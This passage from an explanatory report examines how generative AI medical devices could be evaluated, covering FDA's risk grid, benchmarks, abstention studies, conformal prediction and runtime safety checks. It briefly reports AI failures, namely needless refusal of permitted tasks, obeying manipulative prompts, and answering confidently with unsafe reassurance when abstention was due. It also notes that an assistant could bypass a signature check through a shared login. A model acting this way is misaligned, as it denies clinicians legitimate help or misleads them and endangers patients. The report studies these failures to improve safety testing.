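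The scheme also makes the doctor liable for the most dangerous functions, although the doctor knows much less than the developer about how the system fails. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups object to this kind of responsibility. They want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. FDA could grant this request and still leave doctors open to malpractice claims, because responsibility to a regulator is separate from liability in court.

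### What FDA published

FDA set out its ideas on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This discussion paper is not guidance, even in draft, and FDA states that it proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence manufacturers must submit, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington says formal policy could be months or years away, and notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

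According to FDA, evaluators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but for generative devices the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). FDA compares this with medical training, where no school tests a student on every situation a doctor might meet.

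Sampling is difficult because there is no list of tasks to draw from, the standards of success are unclear and the worst failures are rare. An examination has the same problems because it is also a sample of tasks. The number of possible requests does not by itself make sampling difficult, because 300 random requests without a failure give the same upper bound on the failure rate whether users could make a thousand different requests or a trillion.

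### The risk grid

FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently, in four steps: it gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The vertical axis shows how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. FDA could then ask for more evidence as the risk rises.

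*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps developers get devices through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care is high, even though the software only provides words. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

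Risk also depends on the user. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise an error. A measurement that the user cannot check can also be high-risk, even if it recommends nothing. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't make it less directive.

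The grid works well for a function that someone can describe in advance. The hospital assistant's text box has no fixed place on it, because its place can change with each request. A doctor might begin by asking what a drug is for and end by asking whether to stop it. FDA recognises that conversations can change in this way and would assess realistic sequences of messages. A cautious evaluator could place the whole text box at the point of its highest-risk likely request, but would then require the evidence needed for a stroke decision before the assistant could help with a letter.

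Covington points out that the grid also doesn't settle whether a function is a medical device, how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions correspond to the three existing classes of device risk.

### Benchmarking in three domains

Before release, a device would go through two kinds of evaluation. The first, which FDA calls *benchmarking*, uses reusable tests without patients to measure performance at one point in time. The law firm WSGR describes three domains that would apply to every generative device: safety (whether it avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its intended task), and generalizability (whether it can still do that task under the range of conditions it will encounter). Agents would face additional tests. Innolitics lists ten elements within these groups.

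| Domain | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Obeying manipulative prompts, drifting during a conversation, refusing needlessly |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, interactions or special groups of patients |
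| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, wrong units |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that is hard to follow or coercive, or that encourages overreliance |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Different answers when someone rephrases or repeats a request |
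| Generalizability | Patient subgroups | Worse results for some populations, dialects or literacy levels |
| Agents only | Acting safely | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

Several of these elements test for failures that a licensing exam would miss. Needless refusal counts as a failure in the tests of scope, so a system could not pass by refusing every request. The tests of information gathering might detect an assistant that answers a question about an antibiotic without noticing that the draft order is missing from the record.

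Unlike a licence for the foundation model alone, FDA's test would cover the finished device as users will receive it.

Clinicians who grade the answers would have to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer. FDA would allow a language model to grade if it were also independent of them. Independence would prevent a conflict of interest, but the grading model might still make the same medical mistakes as the device, especially if developers trained both on similar text.

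*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the two halves of the evaluation, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, are essentially verification and validation under new names. But a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive welcomed FDA's paper as an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast". Lenz seems right about the methods, most of which device makers already use. She also identifies a more basic omission, which is that FDA doesn't explain how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Engineers set these requirements during design, and the pass mark should follow from them. The same problem arises when the user sets the task at run time, because the success criterion isn't known in advance.

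### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real users, workflows and patients. FDA therefore describes five methods of *clinical confirmation*, which Innolitics arranges by increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on data from past patients.
- Shadow deployment runs it alongside real care but hides its output from the people giving that care.
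- Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
- Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge its output on real cases.
- Prospective studies follow its use with patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study, but the less demanding methods lose some of their value for an assistant with a text box. In a shadow deployment, doctors never see the answers, so they have little reason to type requests and can't ask follow-up questions. Old records show what happened to patients but don't contain the requests doctors would have typed. A supervised pilot, like the "residency" that Bressman and colleagues propose, produces real requests because the doctors get answers.

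Evaluators also need to decide how well a system must perform. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The fair comparison may sometimes be with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a late appointment with a specialist or no care at all. FDA also recognises that evaluators may need to measure the clinician and device together.

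Comparing the system with a median clinician provides a familiar standard where no answer key exists. However, the two can have the same error rate but make different kinds of errors. If doctors mostly miss rare drug interactions and the assistant sometimes reads another patient's blood result, a nurse or pharmacist who is used to catching doctors' mistakes may not look for the assistant's.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

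FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterward. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. The manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes such as a new underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Analysts could look for gradual decline in performance as patients, data or components change. FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could help with monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate those supervisors.

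Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a device in one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics works for device developers, so it has an interest in cheaper approval, but its argument is still good for software whose users keep inventing tasks.

The protection that monitoring gives depends on how many errors it finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 10,000 requests a month and makes a dangerous error in 1% of them, or 100 requests. If clinicians review 2% of requests and recognise 60% of the dangerous errors in them, they will find 1.2 of the 100 on average, with a 30% chance of finding none all month. Reviewing more requests of the riskiest kinds would help, as would starting with only a few users.

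Lenz doubts that FDA will make the exchange. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

### More than 500 comments

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, containing a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

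The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two-axis grid "a meaningful conceptual advance" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants FDA to refine it and use it to set expectations for evidence. The Chamber also wants the framework to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, and warns that poor calibration in either direction could delay patients' access or discourage investment. The American Medical Association has likewise called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

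Even with agreement that oversight should depend on risk, providers and developers still have to settle who does the testing and who is responsible for failures. FDA's legal authority is also uncertain. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, FDA regulates devices while states license the people who practise medicine, so a device with something like a licence would not fit clearly under either system.

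Some of this disagreement predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Why one case says little about a doctor

The case for competency assessment depends on how well examinations work for people. Many medical schools and licensing bodies use multi-station examinations, in which each candidate moves through a series of rooms. Each room has a different case, often with an actor playing the patient, and an examiner scores what the candidate does.

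Examiners found that a candidate who handles one case well may handle the next badly, which they call *case specificity*. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched doctors work through simulated cases and found that success on one was a poor guide to success on another. In *Assessment of Clinical Skills with Standardized Patients* (1990), Cees van der Vleuten and David Swanson reviewed examinations in which actors play patients. Candidates' inconsistency between stations caused more error than disagreement between examiners, so a dependable test needs many stations and several hours.

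*Generalizability theory*, a branch of statistics for analysing test scores, makes this precise. It divides candidate *p*'s score on case *c* into parts:

score = overall average + person effect + case effect + person-by-case effect

The person effect is how much better or worse the candidate is than others across all cases. The case effect is how easy or hard the case is for everyone. The person-by-case effect is what remains, such as a good candidate's unexpected trouble with a rash. Unless the candidate repeats the case, this remainder also includes luck and scoring errors. The variance of each part measures how widely it is spread.

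If every candidate sees the same *n* cases, the reliability of their ranking is

reliability = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person-by-case) / n]

A reliability of 1 means the exam ranks candidates exactly as an exam with infinitely many cases would, and 0 means the ranking is noise. Suppose the person-by-case variance is four times the person variance. With one case, reliability is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. With sixteen cases, it is 1 / (1 + 4/16), or 0.8.

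| Cases | Reliability of the ranking | Share of the variation on a new case that the exam explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 36 | 0.90 | 18% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 20% |

The last column uses the same formula as the earlier calculation for tasks within one data set. Sixteen cases give a good estimate of which candidate is better on average, but they explain only 16% of the differences between candidates on the next case, which is the one a doctor typing a request wants to know about. Even an exam with unlimited cases would explain only 20%, because most of the variation is specific to particular combinations of candidate and case.

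The case effect doesn't appear in the reliability formula because a hard case lowers everyone's score and doesn't change the ranking. An exam whose cases are all about equally hard has very little case variance but can still have a large person-by-case variance. Case difficulty does matter when a regulator sets a fixed pass mark, since a system might pass only because its cases were easy.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the inconsistency comes from the case as a whole. Geoff Norman and colleagues, in *How Specific Is Case Specificity?* (2006), analysed a Canadian licensing exam with several questions about each patient. Performance varied mostly between questions about the same patient, and much less between patients. If language models behave similarly, an assistant that correctly lists a patient's drugs could easily miss an interaction between them, so evaluators would need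 to vary the question as well as the record.

### A reliable ranking and a bound on harm

An exam's reliability depends on how much the candidates differ, so it can't show whether any of them is safe. Suppose five systems each make a dangerous error in 10% of cases. An exam can't rank them reliably, because their error rates are the same, but it could still measure the 10% accurately. If their error rates instead ranged from 10% to 50%, a long exam would rank them very reliably, but the top-ranked system would still make a dangerous error in 10% of cases.

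The sixteen-case exam has a reliability of 0.8, but even with no dangerous errors in all sixteen cases, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous error rate is about 17%. Getting that bound below 1% takes about 300 independent cases without a dangerous error, which no licensing body could ask of a human candidate.

An AI system can attempt thousands of cases overnight and repeat each one with different wording, so its exam can and should be far larger than one for doctors. New kinds of task still take a lot of work to write and grade.

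### What examiners assume about people

Doctors' exam scores predict some aspects of their later work. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed more than 3,000 Canadian doctors and found that those with low communication scores later received more complaints. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (2014), John Norcini and colleagues studied doctors in the United States who had trained abroad and found lower death rates among hospital patients whose doctors had scored higher on a licensing exam.

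For language models, the corresponding evidence is weaker. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' scores on licensing questions and the safety of their advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that leading models match or outperform clinicians on some diagnostic and treatment decisions. Most of the underlying studies used simulated or neatly written cases, so they don't show that the models are safe in real care.

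A doctor's exam can be short partly because examiners can assume a lot about the candidates, who have spent years in medical school and on wards and share a lifetime of ordinary experience. Examiners don't need to test whether a doctor who can manage a stroke will notice another patient's name on a blood result. A model that can manage a stroke may still miss the name, because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations that examiners know from people. An exam for the hospital assistant therefore has to include checks that seem trivial, such as whether it mistakes the heparin in a drip line for a treatment dose.

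Examiners also expect a doctor to recognise an unfamiliar problem and refer the patient. This is probably the most important assumption for run-time tasks, because referral protects patients when a problem wasn't covered by the exam. Doctors don't always do this, and Ren and colleagues' results on confidence suggest that models may do it worst where it is most necessary. FDA's proposed tests directly address whether a device can detect when a task is beyond its limits, but, like the exams, they can only use tasks that someone thought of.

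Licensing an unsafe AI system also has different consequences from licensing an unsafe doctor. One doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different training may catch the error. If hundreds of hospitals use the same assistant, they all have the same blind spot, and asking a second copy for its opinion won't help much. Doctors also have a reason to be careful because they can lose their careers. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, write that a language model can pass an exam but cannot "be held accountable for the consequences of a clinical decision". Suspending the system's licence would punish the developer, who may well improve the next version, but it gives the system no reason to be careful with its current patients.

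Supervised practice avoids some of these problems, because doctors type their own requests and the assistant works from real records. Its value depends on how thoroughly the supervisors check. If clinicians compare 1,000 independent answers with the underlying records and find no dangerous error, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors is about 0.3% for the kinds of request made in that hospital. If they only read the answers to see whether they sound right, they will miss omissions, such as a warfarin prescription that the assistant left out.

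## Checking a request before the system acts on it

Exams, task samples and capability envelopes produce their evidence before the doctor types a request. Once the request arrives, software can check it using the patient's record. The check could lead to the "off-label" warning that Moor and colleagues proposed, to a question for the doctor, or to abstention.

### From the request to a decision

For the hospital assistant, the check could have four steps:

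1. Classify the request by task kind.
2. Look up whether evaluators have tested that kind, or rate the request's demands and compare them with the capability envelope.
3. Estimate the chance of success on this patient's record.
4. Carry out the request, carry it out with a warning, ask a question, or abstain.

| Request | What the check finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "List this patient's anticoagulant doses" | A tested kind and a simple record | Carry it out |
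| "…and flag interactions with the antibiotic I am about to prescribe" | A tested kind, but the record names no antibiotic | Ask which antibiotic |
| "Is this patient OK for antibiotics?" | Could be any of several kinds | Ask what to check |
| "Put the doses in a table by weekday" | An untested kind, but the doctor can easily check the result | Carry it out with a warning |
| "How do I reverse the warfarin before surgery tonight?" | An untested kind, and an error could kill | Abstain and call a pharmacist |

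The choice in step 4 depends on harm as well as on the chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant gets the request right, *H* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of interrupting the doctor. If a question would remove the risk, the assistant should ask whenever

(1 − p) · H > c

If a missed interaction does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption, the assistant should act without asking only when *p* is above 99.9%. If a badly laid out table does five times as much harm as an interruption, the threshold is 80%.

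The weak point is the estimate of *p*. Predictions from ability profiles were less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, and a model's own confidence is not consistently reliable. In the prediction tasks that Ren and colleagues studied, the AUROC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9. At the low end, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

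### Recognising requests outside the scope

A program that sorts requests can act as a gate. It usually picks the most probable label from a fixed list and accepts it if the probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise it passes the request to a person or a stronger model. Rafe and Das (2026) tested such gates on several tasks in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. In one task, the gate had to sort requests into 150 permitted kinds, but some requests fitted none of them. They point out that a gate needs both a threshold with a known error rate and a way to turn away requests outside its scope. None of the earlier studies they reviewed had measured the two together.

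A hospital that measured errors only on permitted requests would underestimate its error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them outside the scope, and that the gate accepts 800 of the other 900. At a 5% error rate, the gate misclassifies 40 of those 800. If it also accepts 30 of the 100 out-of-scope requests, 70 of the 830 accepted requests, or 8.4%, go to the wrong place.

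Medical requests may be especially hard to sort, because the same question about antibiotics may be in scope for a routine infection and out of scope for possible sepsis. The gate therefore has to check the patient's record as well as the request.

Some clinical systems already redirect questions. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a Mayo Clinic assistant for patients having surgery or other procedures. It answers from approved educational material and should escalate or redirect anything it cannot safely address. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 interactions with it. Its scope is far narrower than that of a text box where a doctor can type any request, so it is easier to define which requests it should accept.

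### Whether clinical models decline when they should

Language models now rarely refuse reasonable medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals in 3,600 answers per model, across nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu. These rates are much lower than those at which agents refused permitted tasks that looked risky, probably because exam-style questions seldom look dangerous.

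The opposite error, answering when the system should abstain, is far more common. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove the details needed to answer multiple-choice medical questions, then added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstention was the right response to 77.6% of the altered questions they reviewed. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases. When it did abstain, it was right 71.4% of the time.

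The last figure is no better than chance, although Machcha and colleagues read it as a sign that the model rarely abstains without need. A model that abstained at random would have been right to abstain 77.6% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 49 questions, in which the model abstained seven times, five of them correctly. A sample that small can't show exactly how badly the model chose when to abstain, but it does show that the model abstained far too rarely.

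Offering an explicit option to abstain changed the models' behaviour more than removing the information did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and letting one family of models think at length before answering made them abstain slightly less. A developer who wants a system to abstain should therefore build that option into the interface instead of expecting the next model to abstain without it.

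Physicians seem to respond to difficulty more than language models do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), both graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain if unsure. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, while the models used the option differently and often sparingly. When a model confidently gives a wrong grade instead of abstaining, physicians get no signal that they should review the answer.

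An external rule can make a model abstain when its own judgment doesn't. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how likely each of 47 drugs was to injure the liver. A search of medical abstracts had found no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. When the models answered from memory, they abstained on 5% to 33% of these 38. The researchers then gave the models the search results and a rule not to judge the risk without direct evidence. All five models abstained on all 38 drugs and still answered for the nine with evidence.

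This shows that current models follow a clear rule, but not that they detect missing evidence, because the software had already counted the evidence for them. How well the rule worked also depended on the search. A later check found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the search had missed five of 14 and the models had withheld five answers that they could have supported. Expert reviewers judged some answers from memory clinically reasonable even though they contradicted the reference label, but the reviewers also found unsafe reassurance.

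### Conformal prediction step by step

A confidence threshold needs a justification, because the answers a model gives with 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. It works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The vague request "Is this patient OK for antibiotics?" shows how it works. Suppose that the hospital has collected 400 past requests and asked the doctors what they meant. This is the *calibration set*. For each request, a language model lists possible readings and gives each a probability. The score of a past request is

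s = 1 − (probability that the model gave to the correct reading)

A high score means the model gave the doctor's real meaning a low probability. To include the correct reading at least 90% of the time, the hospital sorts the 400 scores and takes the 361st smallest, because 0.9 × 401 is 360.9, which rounds up to 361. If this score is 0.85, the assistant keeps every reading of a new request that has a probability of at least 0.15.

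| Reading of the vague request | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Check interactions with current drugs | 0.45 | Yes |
| Check for allergies | 0.30 | Yes |
| Adjust the dose for kidney function | 0.17 | Yes |
| Decide whether the infection needs antibiotics | 0.05 | No |
| Something else | 0.03 | No |

Three readings remain, so the assistant asks the doctor which one is right. If only one had remained, it would have gone ahead.

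The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It has a 361/401 chance, just over 90%, of falling in the first 361 places, and in those cases the set includes the correct reading. Statisticians call the requests *exchangeable* when shuffling them would not change the probabilities.

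### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots in a system called KnowNo. Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The choice matters because metal in a microwave can cause a fire. KnowNo has a language model propose four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and uses conformal prediction to choose which to keep. The robot acts if only one option is left and asks the person which they meant if there are more.

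In the kitchen tests, the target was a correct plan in 85% of cases. Without help, the robot chose a correct plan in 62% of cases. KnowNo and a simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities both reached 87%, but KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases and the simpler method in 81%. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the success rate held and the robot asked for help in 86% of cases. A weaker model therefore leads to more questions for the user instead of more errors, as long as the assumptions are met.

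Besides exchangeability, KnowNo assumes that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers truthfully. In the kitchen, the robot's plans were correct in 87% of cases, but it completed the task in only 76% because execution sometimes failed.

For tasks with several steps, Ren, Dixit and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. The guarantee then covers the entire task, but in a food-sorting test with a 75% target, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

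### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the set includes the correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted error rate, on average over calibration sets and over new requests exchangeable with them. KnowNo uses a stricter version that holds for at least 99% of the calibration sets one might draw. Neither version promises 90% for each task kind, since a good average can hide a rare kind with far lower coverage.

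The guarantee also doesn't promise 90% accuracy on the occasions when the assistant acts without asking. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen and Jais. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. But when Qwen's set held a single answer, that answer was correct only 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Sets with every option, which can't be wrong, had pulled up the average. Those sets were common:

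| Model and language | Average share of options in the set | Questions with every option in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 67% |

Random sets with 90% of the options would also reach 90% coverage, so Jais's sets in Arabic told users almost nothing.

### Why a new task kind can void the guarantee

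The argument about ranks fails when a request is of a kind missing from the calibration set. The model may assign a much lower probability to the correct reading of such requests than it did for the old ones, so their scores rank at or near the end. Coverage could then take any value, including zero. Tasks set at run time cause this problem because users keep inventing new kinds of request.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of coverage on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. For each of 16 open models, they set the threshold on one subject and applied it to another, testing all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

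They also derive a limit on the loss of coverage. It depends on the distance, for each calibration question, between the scores expected with and without swapping that question for the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guaranteed coverage falls by the weighted average of these distances. If every distance were 0.2, a 90% guarantee would shrink to about 70%. But the hospital can't calculate the distances for a new kind of request because it doesn't yet have the correct answers.

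Lin and colleagues propose a partial fix. A classifier learns to tell new requests from old ones, and the method gives more weight to the old requests that most resemble the new. This raised coverage most where it had been lowest, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of the new kind of request, though not the answers, so a doctor's first unusual request would not be enough. It also assumes that requests with similar wording produce similar scores, but "list the doses" and "double the doses" might not.

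Another repair adjusts the threshold after feedback. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), such a method kept the error rate near its 10% target when the questions changed from general to medical, although it became less efficient. The method needs someone to report whether the answers were right, and few hospital users give feedback. It also controls errors only over a long stream of questions, so it doesn't protect the first patient whose doctor asks a new kind of question.

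Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, accepts that the guarantees for a robot "collapse" when its surroundings change, and recalculates them from simulated data. This requires an observable quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how novel a typed request is.

The guarantee can fail even for familiar requests if the software changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing only the settings used to run a model, while the tasks stay the same, can alter the distribution of scores and break the assumptions behind the calibration. A hospital would therefore have to recalibrate after every such change.

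### Certificates with conditions

Safety engineers developed a different kind of check for machines that meet new partners or surroundings after release. They fix the conditions for safety at design time and let software evaluate them in use. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, writes the safety case as a logical statement:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Before release, engineers prove that design *S* meets requirement *R* if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Monitors check those assumptions while the system runs.

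Some assumptions are impossible to check. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth lurched repeatedly because a navigation unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software assumed there would be at most one. Rushby notes that monitoring this assumption directly wouldn't have been feasible, because detecting which component is faulty is the hard part. Similarly, for the hospital assistant, software can check when someone last updated the medication list, but not whether the patient also takes warfarin from another hospital.

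Schneider and Trapp turned the idea into *conditional safety certificates*. Fraunhofer IESE's practical guide *Overture* explains that each certificate lists the guarantees a machine can give, its demands on other machines, and the evidence it gathers itself, all connected by "and" and "or" gates. In one example, a device's guarantee to keep a safe distance holds only while the measured distance is at most 50 metres, someone has approved the installation, and another device guarantees a transmission delay of at most 5 milliseconds.

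Machines match guarantees to demands automatically. The service types must be identical and the values compatible, so a guarantee that a robot will move at no more than 1.5 metres per second satisfies a demand for no more than 2.

A plain-language request doesn't come with a service type. The hospital could certify drug interaction checks on condition that the record names both drugs, the medication list is less than a day old and the interaction database is current. Software could test these conditions, but a language model would first have to classify "Is this patient OK for antibiotics?" as a request for an interaction check. If the model misclassifies 3% of requests, the certificate used in those cases will cover a different task from the one the user requested.

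Before acting, the assistant could show the doctor its translation of the request, such as "Check ciprofloxacin against this patient's anticoagulants?" A doctor who reads and confirms this has in effect chosen a certified task from a menu. Confirmation protects against misunderstanding, but it doesn't help when the task is of an untested kind. Engineers derive certificates from a hazard analysis of a known function, so a new kind of task has no certificate, and the assistant can only abstain or act without one.

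### Whether doctors heed warnings

Prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions for decades, and they dismiss most of the warnings, a pattern often called *alert fatigue*. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Some overrides are sensible. In *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (2003), Saul Weingart and colleagues found that doctors overrode 89% of alerts about severe interactions, but physicians who reviewed a sample of alerts judged more than a third of them inappropriate.

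Warnings about unfamiliar requests could easily be just as unreliable. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 requests are of unfamiliar kinds, and that a check flags 70% of these and 5% of the rest. The check would produce 89 warnings. If the assistant fails on 20% of unfamiliar requests and 1% of familiar ones, only about nine of the 89 warnings would accompany a wrong answer. A doctor who learned that nine warnings in ten are needless would probably stop reading them.

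A warning that is harder to dismiss works better but can do harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), by Brian Strom and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of an alert that put a near-complete block on ordering warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

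Users may answer clarifying questions carelessly too. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the user answers truthfully, but a busy doctor who sees a question after two of every three requests may click the first option. The assistant can reduce this burden by splitting the request. It could list the anticoagulant doses immediately, leave the interaction check visibly blank until the doctor names the antibiotic, and offer to send the question to a pharmacist. A doctor who ignores the blank then has no interaction result to rely on, rather than a result with a warning attached.

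## Detecting failures while a task runs and after it ends

Some failures appear only after the task starts. The laboratory robot told to put the bottles from a bench into the bin might squeeze a bottle until it cracks, drop one, or bin a bottle that still holds solvent. A limit on grip force could prevent the first failure whatever job the robot was doing. Detecting a dropped bottle requires information about whether the robot should be holding something, and detecting that the wrong bottle was binned requires information about which bottles the operator meant. The more a check depends on the details of a task, the harder it is to validate before anyone has set that task.

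### Rules that hold for every task

A robot arm should never press on a person harder than a set force, and the hospital assistant should never place an order without a doctor's signature. Engineers enforce such rules with *runtime assurance*, in which a simple checker monitors a complex system and switches control to a simpler fallback before the complex system can break a rule.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can (Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, 2001). Engineers work out in advance the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe, and the monitor switches to that controller before the machine leaves those states.

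For a robot arm near a person, the fallback can simply be the brakes. If the arm moves at speed *v*, the brakes take time *t* to engage and then slow the arm at rate *a*, it stops after a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 20 centimetres to stop. The monitor therefore has to trigger the brakes while the person is still at least that far away, plus a margin for sensor error and the person's own movement. The calculation doesn't depend on the user's instruction, so engineers can validate the monitor and brakes once, and the evidence holds for later tasks as long as the hardware and the maximum load stay the same.

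The aviation standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones, uses the same arrangement. The complex function doesn't have to meet the usual level of assurance if the monitor, the switch and the recovery function do. For example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, without needing any information about the pilot's mission.

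In the hospital, the ordering system would check the signature, and the fallback would be to leave the order as a draft and tell the doctor. Engineers can test this check thoroughly because it depends on only a few facts: whether there is a signature, whether the signer may order that drug, and whether anyone changed the order after signing. The check protects patients only if the assistant has no other route to the pharmacy, such as a shared login.

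An action can obey every rule and still be wrong. The assistant can draft an order for the wrong antibiotic, which a hurried doctor then signs, and the robot can wrongly throw out the solvent without gripping it too hard. Stricter rules soon get in the way of legitimate work. A grip too weak to crush a plastic cup may also be too weak to open a jar, and a ban on binning liquids would stop the robot from throwing out old juice when an operator wants it to.

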